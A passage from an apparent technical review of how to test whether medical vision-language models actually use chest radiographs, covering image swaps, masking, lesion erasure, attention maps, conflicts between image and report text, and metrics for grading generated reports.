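| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The corner is too easy a control because it often lies outside the lungs. Covering the finding still changed more answers than covering the matched position in all four systems, but the difference was only 4.0 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. Most correct answers stayed the same when the region that was supposed to justify them was covered.

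Some of them should have survived. In 176 of the cases, the radiologist had drawn more than one box for the finding and the mask covered only one. Two radiologists also checked a sample of the boxes, 15 per finding, and both judged only a third of the sample to cover the finding's main location. Their verdicts change how the results for each finding should be read:

| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Boxes both radiologists called accurate |
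|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 50.0% | 69.7% | 29.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Pneumonia | 46.2% | 53.1% | 34.5% | 5 of 15 |
| Enlarged heart | 48.0% | 35.1% | 3.0% | 15 of 15 |
| Consolidation | 9.2% | 37.7% | 32.7% | 3 of 15 |
| Atelectasis | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 5 of 15 |
| Pleural effusion | 5.9% | 8.8% | 25.0% | 4 of 15 |
| Lung opacity | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 1 of 15 |

Edema has some of the highest rates of changed answers, but its boxes fit worst because it often spreads through both lungs, where no single rectangle contains it. Covering the matched position also changed between a third and 58% of the VLMs' correct answers about edema. The high rates are therefore poor evidence that the models had located anything.

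Enlarged hearts give the clearest result, because the heart is in one place and both radiologists accepted every box. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 97% of its correct answers with the heart blacked out. It had answered yes for 99 of the 100 enlarged hearts, which suggests that it answers yes to this question by default. The mask is still imperfect, because the rectangle's width reveals how wide the heart is.

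Human readers are the best guide to how many answers should change when the finding is masked. Two radiologists read 100 of the radiographs with and without the masks, and were told to use the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the relevant part. Covering the finding changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The rates for the three VLMs that use the image were between these, at 20.5% to 27.7% on the same radiographs. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model ignores the finding, and Lotfinia and colleagues based their categories on the swaps alone.

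### Confidence and the comparison with radiologists

If models were less confident in answers that did not depend on the image, a hospital could use confidence to identify those answers. Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen word, yes or no. Among correct answers, they compared confidence between those that changed when the finding was covered and those that stayed the same.

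Confidence was lower for answers that depended on the marked region. It averaged 82.3% for those answers and 93.5% for the rest in Qwen3-VL-32B, and 97.9% and 99.7% in Gemma-4-26B. This makes sense because a borderline answer is easier for any mask to change. But high confidence doesn't show that a model has used the relevant part of the image. Confidence was also high for wrong answers, averaging 94.0% in Gemma-4-26B. Across the language models with a usable confidence value, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 25 to 51 percentage points.

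The two radiologists also answered the questions for 200 unmasked radiographs, half of which had the finding in question. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The image-only reference scored highest of the eight, and the best VLM, MedGemma-1.5-4B, scored 71.5%.

Most of the gap between the systems and the radiologists came from fabricated findings. The four systems that use the image answered yes for 40% to 49% of the radiographs without the finding, while the radiologists did so for 14% and 26%. The systems' sensitivity was 73% to 95%, close to the radiologists' 86% and 90%.

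The radiologists had an advantage because they were given images 512 pixels wide, while the systems were given images only 224 pixels wide. MedGemma-1.5-4B is built for images 896 pixels wide. The researchers repeated the mask test, but not the swaps, on 100 cases at 512 pixels, and the three VLMs ranked in the same order. All the VLMs' scores might have been higher with full-size images.

Three radiologists also read a harder set of 80 radiographs, all of which showed the finding, and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering yes every time. The researchers had chosen many of these cases because VLMs had missed the finding, so the scores do not reflect performance in ordinary practice. The results also show that a comparison with radiologists is uninformative unless it includes patients without the finding.

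### What a swap can get wrong

Label errors lower the swap score of any system that reads images well. If a replacement radiograph labelled "no effusion" actually shows an effusion, a model that correctly answers yes loses credit. The radiologists' balanced accuracies of 86% and 82%, measured against the same kind of label, correspond to swap scores of about 72 and 64, which are more realistic targets than 100. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero whatever the labels are, so label errors cannot make it appear to use the image.

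Features that accompany a finding can inflate the score, because the replacement radiographs matched the original only in the finding's label. For example, many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, so a model that answered yes whenever it detected a drain would appear to follow the label. Testers can reduce this problem by also matching replacements for devices and type of X-ray machine.

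A yes-or-no answer is also a blunt instrument. *ModaLens* measured the margin between the two answers,

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

before and after swapping the image while a radiology report stayed in the prompt. The answer changed in 4.7% of trials, but the margin moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2%. A shift of 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds of yes by about 1.6. An unchanged answer therefore does not mean that the image had no effect, only that the effect was too small to matter to the user.

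The choice of replacement image also matters. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace each question's image with the most similar one that had a different correct answer. This lowered the accuracy of four small VLMs by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, against 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models' use of medical and general images probably differs less than these figures suggest. In a smaller run on four medical benchmarks, the base model scored only 56.5% with the right images and 43.5% with blank ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The different answer may also have belonged to a different question, in which case the replacement could still show what the original question asked about. Choosing replacements by their label for one named finding avoids that problem.

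### Erasing the finding, and results for newer models

All eight systems in the audit have open weights, and none is a frontier model. There is less evidence on stronger models. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reports that replacing the image while keeping the text changed accuracy only slightly for most of them.

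Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine newer ones, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4. Gurram used software that paints over a lesion with plausible tissue, which avoids the black rectangle. As a control, the same software painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The main score again subtracts the reaction to an irrelevant change:

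evidence sensitivity gap = *P*(absent or refer | lesion erased) − *P*(absent or refer | other area erased),

where "refer" means that the model passes the case to a person. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The 507 cases included colonoscopy images, breast ultrasounds, brain scans and chest radiographs. The nine models still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, so they responded to the evidence, but far from reliably.

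The erasures were unreliable. Two trainee doctors, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Either the software had left traces of disease or the doctors were also over-reporting, and in both cases a model's answer of "present" may be reasonable. The colonoscopy result is firmer because the doctors' readings supported the erasure. The frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. For chest radiographs, the best conclusion is that newer models have not been shown to pass.

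Gurram also tried to improve a small model's answers with 270 decision rules, such as requiring more certainty before it reports a finding. None improved its ability to tell an erased lesion from an intact one. There is a mathematical reason for this. If *S* stands for the model's outputs, then for any rule applied to them,

gap ≤ TV(*S* | lesion erased, *S* | other area erased),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of outputs. A rule can only use the separation that is already in the outputs. Making a model more cautious therefore reduces fabrications at the price of more omissions or more referrals.

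Training a model on erased images worked much better. Gurram's MedScope-4B, trained this way, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions, but it also missed all 48 pneumothoraxes in a set of cases from outside the study. Its first stage of training had included just four pneumothorax images. After retraining with more of them, it found 53 of 100 pneumothoraxes in new patients. A model can pass an erasure test partly by reporting few findings of any kind, so testers should always check its sensitivity on unaltered images from other patients.

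### Why attention maps are weaker evidence

Vendors and researchers often support a model's answer with a heatmap. The heatmap usually shows attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens, including image tokens, as it produces each word. If the model reports an enlarged heart, a bright area over the heart makes the answer seem well founded.

*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that medical models' attention maps match the annotated regions poorly on medical images, and interprets this as a failure to use the right evidence. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that models gave 41% less attention to the correct region on questions where rewording changed their answer. It also warns that overlap between attention and the box a radiologist drew is an imperfect measure. Attention weights show which regions a model could draw information from, but a heavily weighted region may have no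 influence on the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps show which parts of a radiograph affect a model's answer. They divided each radiograph into a grid, covered one square at a time, and recorded how far the answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with the attention map. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was −0.10 for the standard MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On a second dataset, MedGemma's was +0.06. Values this close to zero mean that the attention map gave almost no information about which regions mattered.

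Their results also show that a heatmap can mislead in the other direction. LLaVA-RAD, another radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so there was almost no real effect for its attention to match. Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers placed their heatmaps on the marked disease significantly better than chance, so a system can pass this test.

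Other kinds of heatmap did little better. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested 11 methods. To be sure which region mattered, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly, and where editing the finding out of the marked region reversed the answer but editing the background did not. None of the methods found the region reliably. One of the better ones scored well by highlighting nearly the whole radiograph. On one dataset it covered 100% of the marked area, but only 8% of what it highlighted was inside the marks. The researchers' own method scored higher overall. Like the swaps and masks, it intervenes on the image, blacking out one anatomical region after another and measuring the effect on the answer.

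### Running the swaps on local images

A hospital can run the swap test on its own radiographs with three model calls per question. Radiologists should label the images by reading them, at least for a few hundred cases, split equally between those with and without each finding. Testers should give the model images at the size it will receive in use. They should leave the radiology report out of the prompt, because if the report contains the answer, the test can't show whether the model can read the image.

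As in the text tests, testers should run each original case twice to measure how much answers vary between runs. If 5% of answers change with no swap, an 8% change rate after same-label swaps is mostly noise.

The number of cases a hospital needs depends on what it wants to learn. Qwen3-VL-32B gave 849 correct answers on CheXpert, and the 95% interval for its swap score was about 4 points either way. With 200 correct answers, the interval would be roughly twice as wide. That would still be narrow enough to show that a model like this one uses the image, but too wide to rank it against a close competitor or judge each finding separately. For findings where a missed or invented result would do the most harm, such as pneumothorax, the hospital should collect a few hundred cases of each.

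Masking is worth adding for findings confined to one well-defined area. A radiologist should also read the masked images, because an answer that stays the same after masking counts against the model only if the rest of the image could not support it.

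## Testing what happens when the image and the accompanying text disagree

The image swaps in the previous section left the radiology report out of the prompt, but a system in daily use rarely gets an image alone. The invented patient's radiograph comes with an indication, her doctor's stated reason for the examination. The hospital's software may add reports on her earlier radiographs and passages retrieved from her record. Any of this text can be wrong. The indication may repeat a mistaken "known pneumonia", an earlier report may describe an effusion that has since cleared, and a filing error may attach another patient's notes. A conflict test deliberately supplies such text and records whether the system's answer follows the image or the text.

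### Why some reliance on the text is right

Radiologists use the indication too. Most of the 20 studies that Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* found that clinical information made radiologists more accurate. The gain can be small, as in a test described in *Radiology reporting*, where five radiologists improved from 77% to 80% on plain radiographs.

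Bayes' rule shows why the history should matter. Suppose a radiograph shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, and that such a shadow appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. The shadow is then three times as likely with pneumonia as without, so

odds of pneumonia after the image = odds before the image × 3.

A patient with no symptoms who has a routine radiograph before surgery might have a 2% chance of pneumonia before the image is read, and the shadow raises it to about 6%. A patient with fever, cough and crackles in the chest might start at 40%, and the same shadow raises it to 67%. A good system should therefore give different answers for these two patients even if their images are identical.

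An unambiguous image should outweigh the history. If 5% of patients with pneumonia and 75% of patients without it have clear lungs on the radiograph, seeing clear lungs divides the odds of pneumonia by 15. For a feverish patient with a 40% chance of pneumonia before the radiograph, the chance falls to about 4%. Conflict tests should therefore use images that leave little doubt, because following the text can be correct when the image is ambiguous.

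This calculation treats the history and the image as separate pieces of evidence. But a radiologist's report on the same radiograph is a second reading of that image, so the weight it deserves depends on whether the radiologist or the model reads images better.

Misleading text also affects people. In a 1981 study reviewed by Castillo and colleagues, a suggestive history raised the share of abnormalities that readers found from 38% to 84%, but it had also suggested all nine of their false positives. In another study, radiologists reread CT scans after learning the clinical information. That information was wrong in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate. It is therefore unrealistic to expect that wrong text will never affect a model.

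### Exchanging the text or the image for another patient's

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* tested eight models on 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR. Half had a normal radiograph and half had exactly one of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion. The models had to classify each radiograph as normal or abnormal. To create conflicts, the researchers either kept the radiograph and replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis (the text swap), or kept the text and replaced the radiograph (the image swap).

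GPT-5's accuracy was 0.83 with matching text and image and 0.82 with a conflicting image, but it fell to 0.18 with conflicting text, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing. All eight models, including the two medical ones, fell to between 0.17 and 0.34 with conflicting text.

The researchers also report the negative flip rate (NFR), which measures how often correct answers become wrong after a change in the input:

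NFR = (answers right before the change and wrong after it) ÷ (answers right before the change)

The NFR runs from 0, when every correct answer stays correct, to 1, when none does. In the Japanese board examination, for example, 11 of the 57 questions that the text-only model got right were wrong in the version with images, for an NFR of 0.19. Unlike a difference in accuracy, the NFR does not count wrong answers that become right, so gains on other questions cannot offset the losses.

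The reported NFRs range from 0.313 for Janus-Pro, a small open model, to 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro in the text swap, and from 0.020 to 0.155 in the image swap. The text-swap figures are too low to fit the formula. For GPT-5's accuracy to fall from 0.83 to 0.18, at least 0.65 ÷ 0.83, or 78%, of its correct answers must have become wrong, but its reported NFR is 0.619. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, divided by all cases instead of by the correct ones. The same calculation here would explain Gemini 3 Pro's figure but not GPT-5's, so the accuracies are the better guide.

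### How the conflicts were scored

In the image swap, the researchers replaced the original patient's radiograph but kept the text, and they still scored answers against that patient's diagnosis. The 0.82 is therefore the share of answers that agreed with the text and contradicted the image, not a sign of robustness. GPT-5 followed the image in only about 18% of these cases, the same share as in the text swap.

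The table rescores both swaps by how often the model followed the image. For the image swap, this is 1 minus the reported accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, matching inputs | Text only | Image only | Followed image, text swap | Followed image, image swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
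| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two columns agree because the two swaps are almost the same experiment. Each pairs a normal image with abnormal text, or an abnormal image with normal text. Together they count as only one piece of evidence that text dominates.

If GPT-5 ignored the image completely, it would score 0.83 with matching inputs, the same as with text alone. In the text swap, it would follow the image only when it misread the text, a rate of 0.17. The actual figures were very close, at 0.83 and 0.18.

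### What the supplied text contained

How to interpret this result depends on whether the text already included the radiologist's findings. The paper describes the text in two ways, as a report of "radiological findings and clinical interpretation" and as the patient's indication and history. The group's 2025 paper, which used the same method on MIMIC-CXR and eye scans, explicitly states that the prompt included the radiology reports.

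The text-only accuracy of 0.83 also suggests that the models were given more than the clinical indication. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, trained classifiers on another collection to predict five labels derived from reports. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.749 with the indication alone and 0.979 with the full report. AUROC is the probability that a patient with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to accuracies of roughly 68% and 92% on a balanced test set, and 83% lies between them. The comparison is loose, since a frontier model may get more out of an indication than a simple classifier does, but the most likely explanation is that the text included findings in many cases.

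The experiment may show little about what the image could add, because the prompt included the same reports from which a program had extracted the labels. Shahid and Iqbal found that removing the names of the findings and their synonyms did little to fix this, with the AUROC staying above 0.973. A model given the report can score well without the image, and a model that correctly reads a finding the report omits loses credit.

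Following the report may also have been the best policy open to the model. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone and 67% from the image alone. If the two kinds of error are independent and equally common in normal and abnormal cases, the odds that the text is right when the two disagree are

(0.83 ÷ 0.17) ÷ (0.67 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 2.4,

or about 71%. A model that expected text of the usual quality would do best to follow it every time. The experiment made the text wrong every time, and nothing in the prompt revealed this.

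The result shows that the models offer almost no protection when the text is wrong, though it doesn't establish that they give text more weight than it deserves. If a filing error attaches a report with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 will probably repeat that diagnosis even though it has the right radiograph. An instruction to put the image first made no meaningful difference, which fits the calculation, because an instruction cannot make a model read images better.

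### Irrelevant records and reworded prompts

The same study supplemented the current image and text with up to five earlier reports, all written by GPT-5. These covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. The added reports were all normal if the current radiograph was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

The frontier models were much steadier here. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, and their NFRs stayed below 0.03. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71, while the first MedGemma lost only four points.

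This steadiness is good news for hospitals whose software retrieves old records, with two reservations. The current text stayed in the prompt, so a model could resist the distractions by following that text while still ignoring the image. The earlier chest X-ray, which contradicted the current diagnosis, was also relevant. A radiologist would want to know about it because an enlarged heart seldom returns to normal in a few months.

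To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers gave each model the same task in four styles, including a plain question, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured agreement among the four answers with Fleiss' kappa (again 0 for chance, 1 for perfect). In the swap experiment, Qwen2-VL scored 0.80, Gemini 3 Pro 0.76 and GPT-5 0.75, but MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.42 and Janus-Pro 0.05. With the added history, the two frontier models reached about 0.95. A high kappa shows only that the answers are consistent, so a model that follows a wrong report under all four wordings would also score 1.

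### Separating the kinds of context

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) introduces a test that avoids some of these problems. A radiologist checked the report-derived label for the main finding on each of 240 MIMIC-CXR radiographs against the image, changed 26 of the labels, and chose a plausible wrong finding for each radiograph. The test includes each image alone and with five kinds of context, in reliable and misleading versions, for 2,522 items in all.

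Three of the five kinds were text: the indication, the report on an earlier radiograph, and a preliminary note on the current one. For the misleading versions, the radiologist rewrote the text to imply the wrong finding but kept other details, such as side and severity. The other two kinds were an earlier radiograph and an arrow on the current image. The misleading radiograph came from another patient who had the wrong finding. The arrow pointed either at the finding or, in the misleading version, away from it.

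Ten models chose one of 12 labels for each item. The main measure is the share of answers that were right from the image alone and became wrong with the context, which is the same as the NFR. For misleading context, Lee and colleagues also counted how many of the changed answers matched the finding the context implied. The table gives averages over the ten models, with an added column for the difference between the two versions.

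| Added context | Became wrong, reliable version | Became wrong, misleading version | Difference (points) | Changed to the implied finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 | 85.3% |
| Earlier radiograph | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 | 16.5% |

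Models lost between 13% and 42% of their correct answers even when the added context was reliable, so much of the change under misleading context is general instability. The difference column subtracts this instability, much as the swap score does for images. For the arrows, the subtraction is only approximate because the reliable and misleading versions covered different sets of cases.

Misleading text influences the models more than misleading visual context does, and it tends to steer them toward the finding it implies. Pooled over all models, 74.6% of the answers that changed under misleading text switched to the implied finding, compared with 17.6% under misleading visual context. A model switching at random among the other 11 labels would choose that finding 9% of the time. Some of the gap between text and visual context may arise because another patient's radiograph or a misplaced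 arrow implies the wrong finding less clearly than a sentence does.

The preliminary note had the greatest effect. Relying on it is partly defensible because it is presented as a description of the current image. The earlier report describes an older radiograph, so a model that adopts its finding treats an old finding as current. Radiologists can make a similar mistake, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists overreliance on previous reports as a source of error in reading mammograms.

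The models' weak image reading limits all of these results. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and random guessing would score 8.3%. Some of the labels overlap, such as pneumonia, consolidation and lung opacity, which makes the task harder. GPT-5.5 was right in 73 of the 240 cases. If it chose at random whenever it could not identify the finding, about 15 of those 73 were lucky guesses, and a lucky guess ought to change when new evidence arrives. Llama 3.2 had only 20 correct answers, no more than chance, so its flips mean very little. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not point out a conflict.

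Even so, the note had a large effect on GPT-5.5. Its accuracy over all 240 cases was 30.4% from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate note and 10.8% with a misleading one.

Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions on the 73 cases GPT-5.5 had answered correctly. Naming the image as the primary evidence had no clear effect, as in the earlier study. Telling the model to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed with it reduced the share of answers spoiled by a misleading note from 76.7% to 41.1%, and by a misleading earlier report from 54.8% to 37.0%. The researchers did not rerun the versions with reliable text, so the model may have relied less on all text, including text that would have helped.

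### When true context corrects and spoils diagnoses

Accurate context can also mislead a model. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models at a university hospital in Aachen, Germany, on 180 single images divided equally among radiographs, CT and MRI. Each model gave a diagnosis from the image alone and again with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

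The context raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%, or from 134 to 302 correct answers out of 1,260. Among the radiographs, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 22.9%. The context also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones, so it must have corrected more than the net gain of 168.

The models often gave the symptoms as the reason for the diagnosis without naming a feature of the image, so their higher accuracy does not mean that they read the images better. With context, 67.4% of answers still included findings that were not in the image, down from 81.4% without it. In 70.2% of answers, the described finding fit the stated diagnosis, whether or not it was present, so a plausible description is little reassurance that the finding is real.

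The researchers ran these models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The prompt with context also named the type of image and asked for the finding behind the diagnosis, so the patient's details may not explain the whole gain.

### Questions and options that contain a negative

The text of the question can itself lead a model to contradict the image. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which finding was present on a chest radiograph. The options included the right answer (such as "consolidation"), its negation ("no consolidation") and another finding. On 235 such questions about CheXpert images, MedGemma-4B was right 31.5% of the time and chose the negation 153 times. MedGemma-27B chose the negation 105 times, GPT-4o chose it 25 times, and LLaVA-Med never did.

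Asking models to reason step by step reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. A simple program did much better, raising MedGemma's accuracy to 96.6%. When the question asked for a present finding and the model chose "no consolidation", the program changed the answer to "consolidation". But the positive form was the right answer to every question in this test, so the change was almost certain to help. With a real patient, "no consolidation" may be the model's actual reading of the image, and reversing it would invent a finding.

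A fairer test is to ask about the same image in both affirmative and negated wording. *NAST* (2026) describes pairs of chest X-ray questions that differ only in this way. A simple pair would be "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is the chest free of pleural effusion?" The answers should be opposite, so a model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. Testers can count such contradictions without knowing which answer is right.

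### Running conflict tests on local cases

Testers should begin with radiographs whose findings radiologists agree on without seeing the report. They should give the model each image with no text, with its own text, and with conflicting text. They should also pair each conflicting text with an image it fits, so that neither the image nor the text alone reveals whether the two conflict.

The test text should match what the system will receive in use. If the system will run before a radiologist has reported on the image, the prompt should contain the indication and earlier reports but nothing written about that image. If it will also receive the current report, testers should vary the indication and the report separately, because a model may handle a wrong indication well but a wrong report badly.

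| Test | How to build it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale report | Add the patient's own dated report from before a finding appeared or cleared | Describes the current image and mentions the change |
| Wrong-patient text | Attach the notes of another patient of similar age and the same sex | Reports what the image shows and says that the text does not fit |
| Mistaken indication | Change one diagnosis in the real indication, such as adding "known pneumonia" | Reports no consolidation and points out the disagreement |
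| Unrelated records | Add real reports on other parts of the body | Gives the same answer as without them |
| Negated question | Ask whether a finding is present, then whether it is absent | Gives opposite answers |
| Reworded question | Ask the same thing in several styles that staff really use | Gives the same answer each time |

Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* that text inside an image can also mislead a model, as it did when they attached a picture of a fake prescription.

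For the first three tests, testers should score separately the answers that follow the image, those that follow the text and those that report the conflict. A yes-or-no format leaves no room for the third kind, which is usually the most useful to a doctor because the conflict alone doesn't show whether the text or the software's reading of the image is wrong. Testers should also count how often the system reports a conflict when the text and image agree, because staff will soon ignore a warning that is usually false.

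A model that ignored all text would never follow the wrong text in these tests, but it also could not report a conflict. To check that the system uses the history when it should, testers need a second set of images that radiologists consider ambiguous, each run with two different histories. For example, given a faint shadow at the base of the lung, the system should treat pneumonia as more likely when the history includes fever and cough than when it includes no symptoms.

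The NFR is calculated only from cases that the model got right from the image alone, so the test set needs extra cases to make up for the ones it got wrong. GPT-5.5 got 73 cases right, so its rate of 54.8% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. With 200 correct cases, the interval would be about 7 points either way, but a model that reads 70% of clear images correctly would need nearly 290 images to reach 200. Testers should report the NFR for matching text beside the NFR for conflicting text, since only the difference between them measures the effect of the conflict.

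The image-only run can also serve as a safeguard in daily use. *Errors in Radiology* advises radiologists to look at the images before reading the history, to avoid being swayed by it. But in one study in the review by Castillo and colleagues, the history improved detection only when radiologists had it before they viewed the image. Software can read the image both with and without the history and compare the results. If the model finds no consolidation in the invented patient's radiograph alone, but reports one on the right side once "known pneumonia" is in the prompt, either it took the finding from the text or the text drew its attention to something it missed in the first run. A doctor can find out which by looking at the radiograph.

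## Counting invented and missed findings in generated reports

Most of the tests so far scored single answers as right or wrong. A VLM can also write a whole report, which may contain an invented finding, omit a real one and place a third on the wrong side. Grading the report requires breaking it into findings and comparing them with a reference, usually a radiologist's report on the same image.

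### One report, finding by finding

Suppose the invented patient's radiologist wrote: "The heart is enlarged. Small right pleural effusion. No focal consolidation. No pneumothorax." The VLM wrote: "Large left pleural effusion. Right lower lobe consolidation, consistent with pneumonia. No pneumothorax."

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, describe an automatic method with three steps, which a person can also follow by hand. The first step splits each report into single findings and records whether each is present or absent, along with details such as side and size. Negation matters because a plain search for "pneumothorax" would count one in both reports. A negative statement rules out only the finding it names, so "no focal consolidation" does not rule out the effusion. A diagnosis and the signs that define it count as one finding, so the consolidation and the pneumonia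 are counted together.

The second step pairs findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports disagree about it, so the radiologist's "no focal consolidation" pairs with the consolidation reported by the VLM. If these findings were left unpaired, that one disagreement could count as two errors. The third step grades the differences within each pair and any unpaired findings.

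| Radiologist | VLM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Small right pleural effusion | Large left pleural effusion | Wrong side and wrong severity |
| No focal consolidation | Right lower lobe consolidation, pneumonia | Fabrication |
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Correct |

The VLM's report has four errors if every wrong detail counts, but three under RadMatch, which counts each finding at most once. Published error counts can differ solely because they use different counting rules.

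The method also treats any finding the reference report does not mention as absent. If the radiologist had left out the enlarged heart because it was unchanged, as often happens in routine reports, a VLM's correct mention of it would be counted as an invented finding.

A raw count gives all errors equal weight, although doctors consider some more serious than others. According to *ReEvalMed* (2025), clinicians consider it a serious error to give a tumour's size as 4 cm instead of 8 cm, but they tolerate different wording or an extra benign finding. Radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant. Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists mark errors in 300 CT reports. Agreement within pairs, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Tau is 1 when two people rank all the reports in the same order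 and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

### What the automatic measures count

The earliest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score how much wording two reports share, so they penalise harmless paraphrases and can miss factual errors. Label-based F1 compares the labels that a program assigns to each report. Here the radiologist's report has two positive labels (enlarged heart and pleural effusion) and the VLM's has three (pleural effusion, consolidation and pneumonia). One label matches, two are extra and one is missing, so F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.40. The effusion counts as a full match even though the VLM's report gives the wrong side and size, and the mistaken pneumonia counts as two errors because it has two labels. Findings outside the program's fixed list of labels don't affect the score.

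RadGraph F1 compares the words for anatomy and observations in the two reports, and the relations between those words, such as "small" modifying "effusion". It counts a wrong side as one mismatch among many, so writing "left" for "right" lowers the score about as much as a harmless change of adjective. But *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* points out that a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side can lead a clinician to put a needle or drain into the wrong half of the chest.

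Newer measures have a language model compare the generated report with the reference report. In GREEN, the model counts significant and insignificant errors in six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity and two kinds of mistake about changes since an earlier image. The prompt, reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), also includes an instruction to evaluate "only the findings that appear in both reports", which, taken literally, excludes false and missing findings.

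Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, go further and weigh each abnormal finding by its consequences. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, one that would change the patient's care 0.5, a minor one 0.25 and an expected or benign one 0. Age and the reason for the examination affect the weight, so a calcified aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count at 25. A finding that appears in both reports earns

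credit = *w* × *w* ÷ (*w* + *e*),

where *w* is its weight and *e* adds 0.5 for each significant mistake in its details. Suppose all three abnormal findings in the example have a weight of 0.5. The effusion has two such mistakes, so it earns 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.17. The invented consolidation costs 0.5, which exceeds the credit by *A* = 0.33. In that case the score is −*A* ÷ (1 + *A*), or −0.25. When the credit is larger, the score is the credit minus the cost of false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference.

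On CRIMSON, a report that calls an abnormal radiograph normal scores exactly 0, so −0.25 means that the radiologist would have done better to start from a blank normal report. But omissions alone can never push the score below 0, so a report that misses a life-threatening pneumothorax scores 0, while one that also invents a nodule scores −0.33. A hospital that uses CRIMSON should therefore count missed urgent findings separately.

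### How well the measures agree with radiologists

Corbière and colleagues compared several measures with radiologists' error counts on four test sets. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | CT reports, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
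| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

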